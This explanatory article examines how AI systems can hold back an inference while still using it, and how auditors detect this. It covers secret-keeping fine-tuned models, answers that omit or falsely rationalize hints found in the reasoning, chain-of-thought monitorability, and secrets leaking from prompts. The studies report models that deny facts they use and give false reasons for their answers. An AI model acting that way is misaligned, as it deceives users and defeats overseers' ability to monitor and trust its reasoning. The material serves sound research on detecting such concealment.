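# Declining to state an inference versus being unable to make it

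## What it means to hold back a conclusion or be unable to reach it

AI systems routinely make inferences, which are conclusions they draw from evidence or from other things they have learned, without being told them. For example, a shopping assistant with access to a customer's purchases, searches and messages may infer that she is pregnant, though she has told no one. The company that runs the assistant may have good reasons to keep it from revealing this, and there are two broad ways to do so. Output-level suppression stops the assistant from stating the conclusion but leaves intact everything that produces it. Capacity removal takes away something the assistant needs to reach the conclusion.

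To the customer, an assistant that holds back a conclusion can look identical to one that can't reach it. The two cases differ in what else the assistant can still do, how easily someone can undo them, and whether the pregnancy continues to affect what she sees. The difference also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, partly because of an argument about what would happen if developers trained an AI not to think about deception.

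### Four states

In the simplest case, the system tells the customer what it has inferred. Amazon does something close to this with its About You feature, which lists what the company has concluded about each shopper from browsing, purchases and conversations with its voice assistant, Alexa. Lindsay Owens, who runs the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, opened hers for NPR's *How personal data is being used to control what customers see and pay* (2026). The list included a preschooler of around three, and her son had turned three in August. That is unnerving, but shoppers can at least correct an inference they can see, and Amazon invites them to.

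A system can also withhold a conclusion and still act on it. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) gives the best-known account. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, found about 25 products that together yielded a pregnancy score and a rough due date for each shopper. A catalog that congratulated women on their pregnancies would have alarmed those who had told the store nothing. According to an executive whom Duhigg quotes, the marketers therefore put lawn mowers next to the diapers and wineglass coupons next to the baby clothes, and women who thought the mix was random used the coupons. Target replied that almost all of the article's statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to identify which. If the account is right, Target hid its conclusion from shoppers but still used the score to decide who got the diaper ads.

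Suppose Target had computed the scores but mailed every household the same booklet. The conclusion would exist in the system, and anyone with access could read it, but it would not affect what Target sent. An unused conclusion is easy to picture as a column of scores in a database, but much harder to recognize inside a neural network, which has no labeled columns. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes a continuum from explicit labels to implicit encoding. At one end, the social platform X let advertisers include or exclude users by labels such as "communist". At the other, recommendation algorithms encode ideology in user profiles as a by-product of predicting what people will engage with. Deleting the labels fixes the advertising system but not the recommenders. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think the recommenders also exploit what they encode,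 which would make them like Target's actual coupon mailings rather than the unused scores, but nobody can tell that from the encoding alone.

Last, the system may be unable to reach the conclusion. Shoppers have tried to cause this by withholding data. In The Atlantic's *I Tried to Keep My Pregnancy Secret* (2022), a health-privacy scholar describes buying pregnancy tests and prenatal vitamins in cash, searching the web through a VPN (a service that masks a user's internet address), and switching off her phone's location tracking, or leaving the phone at home, for medical appointments. She still received a diaper ad in the week she lost the pregnancy, and never found out how it reached her. The ad does not establish whether any company had inferred her pregnancy, since many people who are not pregnant see diaper ads. More generally, outsiders can rarely confirm that a system is unable to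 make an inference.

### Three ways of being unable

The scholar was trying to withhold premises, the facts from which the conclusion follows. Target already had decades of sales records, but it needed a link between purchases of products such as lotion and zinc supplements and pregnancy. Pole found that link in the store's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates and he could watch how their shopping changed as the date approached. Without the registry or something like it, Target would have had all the premises but no way to connect them to pregnancy. A third option is to leave the premises and the link in place and erase the result, either by deleting the score wherever the system stores it or, in a neural network, by removing the pattern of internal activity that carries it.

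These fail in different ways. A user can supply the missing premises, say by mentioning morning sickness in a chat. Someone can state the missing link, the system can learn it from new examples, or a capable system may well work it out alone. Erasing the representation, which looks like the most direct approach, leaves the purchases and the link in place, so the system may compute the score again in a form that the erasure did not target.

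### Where the usual methods act

Instructions, refusal training and output filters are all forms of output-level suppression. An instruction is text that the developer places before the conversation, telling the model not to mention something. It doesn't change the model itself. In refusal training, developers reward the model over many examples for declining certain requests. This builds the habit into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights too. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's draft and blocks it if the conclusion appears there. It also leaves the model unchanged.

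Steering works on the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give a typical recipe. Take *n* pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on both members of each pair, and average the differences between the activations *a* at some layer:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

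Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations, which pushes the model toward one side of a contrast or the other. This may push the model away from talking about pregnancy, or it may wipe out the component that encodes pregnancy, and no one can tell from the output alone which has happened.

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge, or only appears not to. *Distinguishable Deletion*, an ICML machine-learning paper, argues that existing methods steer the model away from a few particular answers while related knowledge stays spread through the network. Its own method trains the model toward an "unknown" state, in which every next word is about equally likely. This target is stricter, but it still only describes the model's output, so reaching it does not by itself prove that the knowledge is gone.

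The earliest method is data filtering, in which developers remove documents on a topic before training so the model never learns from them. In theory this is the cleanest way to remove a capacity, but it removes premises and explicit statements linking them to the conclusion, and a model might reconstruct either from the remaining documents.

### Telling the states apart

The obvious test is to ask the assistant directly whether the customer is pregnant. Correct answers across many customers show that it can make the inference. A refusal leaves the question mostly open, because the assistant may have reached the conclusion and be using it to pick diapers, may have reached it without using it, or may never have reached it.

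Testers can reword a question to see how much the suppression covers. If the assistant declines to discuss pregnancy but will estimate when the customer might need a crib, the suppression covered little more than one phrasing. If none of the rewordings elicits the inference, testers still don't know whether another would.

An indirect task doesn't mention the subject, but its output depends on the conclusion. Testers might ask for skin cream suggestions for two groups of customers who differ only in signs of pregnancy, and check whether retinoids, which doctors advise against in pregnancy, are missing from one group's list. This is the main test for silent use, but correlations can produce misleading results. A customer who buys unscented lotion may get suggestions for unscented soap because the two sell together, not because of any conclusion about pregnancy. Finding no difference on one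 task also doesn't rule out that the conclusion affects the next.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The simplest kind measures how far the activations point along a chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early studies used probes to look for sentence length or syntactic categories in a network's layers, and found many kinds of information there. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed it did.

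Pole's model was in effect a probe on Target's sales records. He trained it on the registry, and it could then infer pregnancy from the purchases of women who had never registered. The classifier made that inference, which was not already in the sales records. In the same way, a sufficiently powerful probe can extract a conclusion from activations that contain only the premises. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can also succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and it advises treating a probe's success as a hypothesis. To confirm it, researchers have to erase or alter what the probe reads and check whether the model's behavior changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found only a small overlap between the features a truth probe weighted most and those to which the model's answers were most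 sensitive. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

Further training is the crudest of the tests. Testers fine-tune the system, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples, and check whether the ability returns. If it returns quickly, and the examples do not contain the missing knowledge, the system probably had the ability all along. Testers need to compare the result with that of a system that never had the ability, because enough training will teach almost anything from scratch.

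### Measuring what slips out

Even if the assistant never mentions pregnancy, someone who watches its recommendations may still learn a good deal about which customers are pregnant. Leakage measures how much they can learn. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the customers are pregnant, and that the assistant shows a certain ginger tea to 80% of them and to 20% of the rest. Without seeing the recommendations, an observer guessing whether a customer is pregnant would be right 50% of the time. The best strategy after seeing them is to guess "pregnant" when the tea appears and "not pregnant" when it doesn't, which raises the accuracy to 80%.

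Information theory offers a second measure, in bits, where one bit is what it takes to settle an even yes-or-no question. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20, whichever way the tea went, and the uncertainty that remains is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The observer has gained the difference, about 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information between the conclusion and the behavior. Heidari and colleagues use mutual information to compare what a model represents with what it states.

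Measuring leakage in bits is useful because guessing accuracy can miss it entirely. If a more realistic 5% of customers are pregnant and the other rates stay the same, a customer who sees the tea has about a 17% probability of being pregnant, more than three times the starting figure. The best guess for every customer is still "not pregnant", so accuracy stays at 95%. But the mutual information is about 0.06 bits, out of the roughly 0.29 bits there were to learn.

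Leakage also builds up over several recommendations. If the fifty-fifty shop adds a second product with the same rates as the tea, and the assistant picks it independently of the tea within each group, an observer who sees both can be 94% sure of the customer's group. Leakage also depends on how much the observer can see. Target's shopper saw one booklet and assumed that the rest of the street had received the same one. An analyst with a few thousand booklets and the baby registry would soon have noticed that the diapers were targeted, even with lawn mowers mixed in.

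### Refusals that give the secret away

A refusal can reveal more than any recommendation. Suppose a relative with access to a customer's account asks whether she is pregnant, and the assistant says "no" when she isn't but declines to comment when she is. Anyone who has noticed this pattern will read a refusal as a yes. In the shop where half the customers are pregnant, this reveals one full bit, the most possible, even though the assistant never says that a customer is pregnant.

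Database researchers were working on this problem by 1983, when Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet wrote about answering queries without revealing secrets. Later work, called controlled query evaluation, puts a program called a censor between the user and the database. The censor compares each answer with a list of secrets and a log of what the user has already learned, then lets the answer through, withholds it, or replaces it with a false one.

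Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's rules. In one of their examples, a file on job applicants must not reveal that an applicant has cancer, though it may reveal that an applicant does not. The file may also lack this information, so the true answer to a question can be "yes", "no" or "unknown". *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) gives the following results for the censors when "yes" is the only harmful answer.

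| What the database holds | Naive refusal | Safe refusal | Safe lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | refuse | refuse | "unknown" |
| No | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Nothing on record | "unknown" | refuse | "unknown" |

The naive censor refuses in only one case, so a refusal reveals that case. The safe censor also refuses when there is nothing on record, only so that a refusal no longer reveals which case holds. Honest users get fewer answers as a result. Biskup and Weibert show that a refusing censor needs some of these extra refusals to be secure, and that theirs uses as few as possible.

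Lying avoids refusals that could give a secret away, but it has its own problems. If a censor only refuses, every answer it gives is true, which matters to a nurse choosing a drug. A censor that lies must also stay consistent. If it denies both cancer and AIDS to a user who knows that the applicant has one or the other, the user can tell that it lied, so it must also keep users from learning that the applicant has one of the two. Sometimes "yes", "no" and "unknown" would each reveal something harmful, so no lie is safe. A censor that may either lie or refuse then refuses, whatever the truth is. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, concluded that when users do not know what is secret, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying and give more useful answers.

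These guarantees don't limit how confident a user can become that a secret is true. A censor counts as safe if the user can never rule out that the secret is false, however unlikely that is. Suppose a shop's records contain "yes" for 50% of customers, "no" for 40% and nothing for the remaining 10%. Under the safe refusal rule, a refusal still means "yes" five times out of six. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, designed for an attacker who knows everything except the data itself. Its answers must be ones the same censor could have given over data with no secrets in it, but this requirement doesn't limit how likely the secret is either.

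A refusal reveals nothing about the answer if it depends only on the question. For example, if an assistant declines every question about pregnancy, regardless of who asks or what the records contain, its refusals don't reveal whether a customer is pregnant. But the assistant also can't help a customer who wants to know which skin cream is safe for her during pregnancy.

### Three questions for every case

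Secrecy and usefulness conflict whichever method a developer picks, so any attempt to keep a conclusion out of an AI system's output should account for the useful, permitted abilities lost along with it. For example, withholding purchase records from an assistant prevents it from inferring a pregnancy, but also from reminding users to reorder vitamins.

Another question is how robust the suppression is, both when a user rephrases the request and when someone deliberately tries to undo it through further training or direct changes to the activations.

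If a conclusion is never stated but still affects recommendations or refusals, how much of it could a patient observer work out from them?

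## Models that use a fact and deny or omit it

Target's marketers, if Duhigg's account is right, used a conclusion about their shoppers and hid it from them. In October 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built language models that do the same on a small scale. They trained each model to apply some fact in its answers and to deny knowing it when asked, then measured how often an investigator could still uncover the fact. Because they had planted the facts, they could mark every guess right or wrong, which nobody outside Target could do with its coupons.

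### Teaching a model the user's gender

The researchers began with Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google that anyone can download. They fine-tuned it on 500 questions that users ask about themselves, with every reply written as if the user were a woman. For example, a user asks how much iron someone with her characteristics needs each day, and the reply gives 18 milligrams and mentions menstruation and pregnancy. They trained a second version on replies written for a man, in which the answer to the same question is 8 milligrams. Other replies rest on stereotypes. When asked how long the user spends matching the colors of an outfit for an important event, the first version learns to answer "a noticeable amount of time" and the second "just a few minutes".

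No user in these examples gives a gender, and no reply states one. To answer new questions consistently, the model has to infer from the pattern of replies what gender the user is supposed to be. This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts seen in training that are not in the prompt. The inference is a short one, though, because the iron reply in the female set contains a fairly obvious hint: it opens with what "most women" need.

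The researchers then trained the model to deny that it could tell the user's gender. They used 150 more examples in which a user asks what gender they are and the assistant replies that it cannot determine personal attributes. The model began to confuse questions about the user's gender with questions about its own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which a user asks for the assistant's gender and it answers that an AI has none. Finally, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. An earlier draft of the work had left the chat out, and the secret showed up so strongly in the models' activations that tools for reading them looked unrealistically good.

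They built two other families of models. The models in the first family, also based on Gemma, play the party game Taboo. Each gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training examples, but refuses to say it. The second family uses Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. These models receive an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. They follow the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it. The secret is in the prompt, so the model only has to decode it.

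### Checking that the fact is in use

A refusal alone doesn't show that the model has worked out the user's gender, so the researchers wrote 400 new two-choice questions whose right answers depend on the user's gender, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. Untrained Gemma scored near chance. The trained models scored close to an untrained Gemma whose prompt began by stating the user's gender.

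The researchers tested the other families similarly. GPT-4 rated how clearly 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word, and GPT-4.1 rated how well replies followed 20 encoded instructions not used in training. For comparison, they gave untrained models the word or the instruction in plain text.

The gender model can be made to name the gender outright, though its training only taught it to avoid doing so. This is evidence that the model has reached a conclusion about the gender and hasn't just learned a style of speaking that mentions iron and outfits more often. The chromosome question also makes that alternative harder to believe, but it is weaker evidence.

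Unlike the shopping assistant, which draws its conclusion from one customer's purchases, the gender model treats every user as a woman and infers nothing about the individual. It shows that a conclusion formed in training can guide a model's answers while the model denies having it, but not how well denial would hide a conclusion drawn from an individual's own data.

### Getting the fact out

The investigator, or auditor, was another language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for and guessed it from a single exchange. Some exchanges were ordinary requests, and others were direct demands for the secret. The table gives the results for direct demands, using the best method of each kind. Random guessing gets the gender right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses and the table gives a similarity score for the best one, so that figure isn't strictly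 comparable with the others.

| What the auditor could use | User's gender | Secret word | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50% | 1% | 13% |
| The reply and readings from the model's activations | 87% | 4% | 52% |
| Text only, with the model continuing a passage that the auditor began | 98% | 7% | 97% |

Text-only access worked best in all three families, and it doesn't require seeing the model's internals. It requires more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window allows, and its results depend on wording. In a preliminary test with ten openings, the success rate for gender ranged from 45% to 88%. An auditor who tried only the worst opening would have concluded that the model wasn't concealing anything.

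The 7% success rate for the secret word overstates how well the model concealed it. Training had suppressed the English word and little else. When the researchers combined the same method with a request for the word in another language, the success rate rose sharply.

Readings from the activations did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct demand without recalling the secret, which leaves little to read. Ordinary requests make the model use the secret, and on these the readings raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 85% for the secret word and from 52% to 85% for gender. The same readings taken from untrained Gemma gave only 30% and 50%, so the information came from the training and not from the auditor's own inference, as can happen with a strong probe.

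The figures for ordinary requests without any readings, 42% and 52%, measure leakage. The first is unsurprising because a Taboo hint is meant to help someone guess the word. The second is barely better than chance, but the researchers deliberately picked questions to which gender rarely matters, such as posture at a desk or eye strain from screens. When the same model is asked about iron, its answer reveals the gender. Denying the secret when asked directly did not keep it out of answers that depended on it.

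Tools for reading activations have since improved. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them. On the same secret-keeping models, it found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Text-only methods did worse than this on the word, but the best of them still does far better on the instruction.

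How openly a model refuses is a poor guide to whether it still holds the fact. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained secret-word models in two styles. Cooperative models kept playing and giving hints, while strict ones refused much more often. The strict models look more secretive in their replies, but the paper warns that the word may still be in their activations.

### Concealment that nobody planted for an experiment

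All of these secrets came from one short round of fine-tuning, on models that were small even by the standards of the time. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a secret learned through longer, more complicated training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to find. They also concede that a person could probably uncover these secrets by chatting with the models for a while, which makes it hard to show that special methods are needed.

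*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by studying concealment that already existed. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or state falsehoods about them, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 test questions covering more than 1,500 true facts. Over ten attempts at each question, one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it produced 73%. The extra training didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. Text-only methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method completely eliminated false answers.

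The censored models could also use their knowledge to check answers. The researchers showed them their own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged almost as well as an uncensored one, so they could recognize falsehoods they had just produced. But this is recall of facts about the world, and it involves less inference than the gender model does.

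### Hints that appear in the reasoning and vanish from the answer

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. Users often see only the answer, but developers and researchers with access can also read the chain of thought. They can therefore catch a model using information that its answer leaves out, without having to train the model to deny anything.

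Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces doubts about models' written reasoning to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention why. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on it varied from task to task. *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models* reported that models fine-tuned against unwanted behavior sometimes gave ethical-looking reasoning and then an unethical answer. By 2025, Chen and colleagues had found that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39%.

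Most of these studies compare a model's reasoning with what drove its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, instead compares the reasoning with the text of the answer. Young took 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge and added hints pointing to a wrong option. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had picked this option before, and an answer key obtained without authorization. Twelve open-weight reasoning models chose the hinted wrong option 10,506 times. For each case, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

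Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. In 55.4% the hint came up only in the reasoning. The reverse, a hint mentioned in the answer alone, happened in 0.5%. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Hinted wrong answers chosen | Hint mentioned only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
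| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The kind of hint also mattered. Models that deferred to the professor usually admitted it, and in only 38.7% of those cases did they mention the professor solely in their reasoning. The figure was 62.7% for the unauthorized answer key and 72.2% for the supposed earlier answer.

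These omissions are not necessarily all concealment. The models at the top of the table most commonly answer with a single letter, which is normal for a multiple-choice question and leaves out any reasons, good or bad. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention a hint in any of its 819 answers, but an answer that reads only "B" can't mention one. About 6.5% of the responses also hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgment, though Young estimates that this changed the overall rate by at most three percentage points.

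The word search is also crude because its list includes everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "previously", which are bound to appear more often in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. In the companion study, a similar search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning, but the figure was 69.7% when a language model was used to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

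Some cases are harder to excuse. In its reasoning about a medical question, DeepSeek-R1 gave reasons to think diabetes makes urinary infections more likely, which was the correct option. It then chose the option the hint suggested, that diabetes makes mineral deposits on catheters less likely, and justified it with a physiological explanation that appears nowhere in its reasoning. In other cases, GPT-OSS-120B planned in its reasoning what to leave out of its answer.

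DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B are the two models in the table that are most open about using hints. Qwen3.5-27B was misled by the most hints, and DeepSeek-R1 by the second most. DeepSeek-R1 answered 87% of the questions correctly without hints, but when a professor endorsed a wrong option, it chose that option on 328 of 498 questions. Its openness is useful because it gives the user a chance to discount the answer, but it didn't make the model any better at resisting the hint.

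### Asking the model why

The obvious way around the single-letter problem is to ask the model for an explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, giving it a reason to leave out one item that nearly always appears, such as Einstein. Some reasons were absurd (the model hates humans) and others plausible (pseudoscientists have co-opted Einstein's name). The expected items appeared in over 99% of lists without the inserted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason.

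The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was absurd, Qwen3-8B admitted it in 1% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5% and Qwen3-235B in 18%. Otherwise the models tended to give a more respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. When the planted reason was plausible, the rates rose to 14%, 35% and 71%. All these rates are somewhat too low, because the researchers also asked the question about lists that had kept the item. Still, Qwen3-235B could evidently report a planted reason when it was plausible, so an inability to identify the reason can't explain why it usually left out the absurd one.

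### Inferred preferences leave fewer traces

In both of those studies, the hint or reason was stated explicitly. A conclusion the model must draw itself is harder to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with material about the user. Sometimes a summary stated the user's leanings, and sometimes the model had to infer them from raw emails, notes or browsing history. Among answers that followed the user's leanings, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

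It did so less often for inferred leanings on all 15 models. Gema and colleagues tested 11 of the models separately, and all could identify the user's side more than 80% of the time, so they weren't simply failing to read the material. A gap of 13 to 14 percentage points remained even between stated and inferred leanings that the models rated equally clear.

They also had a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored. Between a tailored answer and an untailored one, it scored the tailored answer higher a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the reasoning raised this by at most two percentage points.

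Written reasoning may be even less helpful for the newest models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought and can do a much wider range of tasks without one. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, more cases will look like the 11.8% in which Young found no mention of the hint anywhere.

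## A secret in the prompt that shapes what the model writes

Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to keep a secret. Developers more often put the secret in the prompt, next to an instruction not to reveal it. For example, a note at the start of each session might tell a shopping assistant that the customer is pregnant and that it must not bring this up. The note states the fact, so the model has nothing to infer, and the setup is a simple test of how much an instruction can keep out of the model's output.

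Older models often revealed the secret outright. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), they disclosed private information 39% to 57% of the time despite instructions to keep it private. Newer models are much better at not stating the secret, but it still affects what they write.

### Matching a story to its secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 words included "violin", "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice". A guesser, usually the same model as the writer, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

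No story contained its secret word, but the guesser still picked correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly below chance, at 45% and 42%. Some of the leaks were obvious. With "lighthouse" as its secret, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens. When the guesser had to name the word from scratch, with up to 20 attempts, it succeeded in 45 of 210 trials.

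Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so models aren't just recognizing their own habits. Accuracy also depends on which words are used. It fell to between 60% and 70% for Llama 4, DeepSeek and the two Claude models when the words were nouns drawn at random from a list of common ones, such as "pair" and "panel".

The instruction did help most of the models hide the word. When Holtzman and West gave Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a word without asking them to keep it secret, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time. The instruction lowered the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three models and to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

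### Trying harder to hide the word

If the secret had no effect on the story, the guesser would be right half the time. A score reliably below 50% means that the secret changed the story in a way the guesser detected but misinterpreted, so the secret is less well hidden than it would be at 50%.

The difference was small under the plain ban but became large when Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid any theme, image or word choice associated with the secret. The guesser's accuracy fell to 30% for Grok 4, to between 21% and 27% for Llama 4, Gemini and the two Claude models, and to 9% for GPT-5.4. Only DeepSeek, at 47.5%, was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Opus 4.6 was told to hide "patience" and wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall, speeds down a highway and smashes up a desk, so a guesser looking for the "patience" story naturally picks the other one.

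An observer who knows that the writer was avoiding its secret can reverse the guess and be right 70% to 91% of the time for the other six models. Each choice between two stories involves one bit of information. GPT-5.4's stories revealed about 0.02 bits of it under the plain ban and about 0.57 bits under the stronger instruction, more than twice the 0.26 bits that Llama 4's stories revealed under the plain ban.

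The stronger instruction did make the word much harder to name. Successful guesses from scratch fell from 45 of 210 trials to 2. The instruction therefore offers decent protection against a stranger with no idea of the secret, but much less against a relative who already suspects a pregnancy and only wants to confirm it. Even that relative would need to interpret the avoidance correctly, which is not easy. When Holtzman and West told guessers to look for conspicuous absences, the guessers began to beat chance on only two of the six writers tested, Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.

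When Sonnet 4.6 was told to hide its secret word, it wrote about a lighthouse in 10 or 11 of 15 stories, including those for "copper" and "entropy". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room, so anyone who had read a few of the other stories could work out the secret from the missing lighthouse. The database censor that refuses only when the true answer is "yes" has the same flaw, because its refusal reveals the answer.

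### Jokes, small models and decoys

Short jokes did not reveal the secret to the guesser, whose accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%, largely because several models told the same joke whatever the secret was. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus 4.6 told the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Five-paragraph essays clearly leaked the secret only for Llama 4, which tended to reveal it through its choice of topic, such as live music for "violin".

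A story needs a setting, characters and images, and Holtzman and West suggest that the secret influences the model's choice among options that would otherwise be about equally likely. Their prompts contained little besides the secret, so few other details could affect that choice. They acknowledge that the secret might have less effect in a longer prompt, and that single words in creative writing are very different from real confidential information.

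Small models didn't leak much either. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while accuracy reached 84% with a 70-billion-parameter model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, accuracy was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion.

The researchers also tried giving the model a decoy, another word to focus on so that it would avoid thinking about the secret. This worked almost perfectly for Llama 4, where accuracy on the real secret fell to 51% and accuracy on the decoy was 71%. Accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek, but Sonnet 4.6 showed no such drop. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) makes a similar case for models that write out reasoning toward an answer they already have. It argues that forbidding them to reveal the answer keeps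 the reasoning anchored to it, and that giving them a structure to follow works better.

### Numbers that turn up too rarely

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested a secret more like a PIN. They gave eight commercial models a random number to keep confidential, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then tried to work out the number from the models' answers to harmless requests.

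With two-digit secrets, the researchers recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of the numbers from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where a random guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. With eight digits, they got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. These are the best results from many combinations of request and method, and they assume an observer who has studied the same model beforehand. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the numbers, which fits the results for stories, since a number like "47" doesn't suggest a plot the way a word like "violin" does.

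Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from avoidance. A model that must protect a number writes that number less often than chance would predict, even when it is producing numbers for some unrelated purpose. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(chance)

where P(secret) is the protected number's share of the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(chance) is 1 in 100 for two digits. A score of 0 means that the model treats the secret like any other number, and 1 means that it never writes it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so its secret turned up only 37% as often as it should have.

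Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. Eight models is a small sample, and the correlation mostly reflects a split between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. It doesn't explain the order among the models that leak a lot. For example, Opus 4.6 avoids its number slightly less than GPT-5.4 does but leaks more.

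Two other tests support the explanation better. When the researchers put several numbers of the same length in the prompt and protected only one, they recovered it with accuracy far above chance but could not recover the others. They also varied the wording of the instruction. With a terse request to keep the number private, they got 5% of Opus 4.6's digits right, no better than chance. With a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, they got 64%. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its number almost completely under every wording. A developer who notices a leak will naturally write a sterner instruction, which makes the leak worse on some models.

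Neither GPT-5.4 nano nor Grok 4.1 Fast leaked above chance on secrets of four digits or more. Neither avoided its secret number much, so there was little to detect. But the researchers recovered single-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast 99% of the time and from GPT-5.4 nano 37% of the time.

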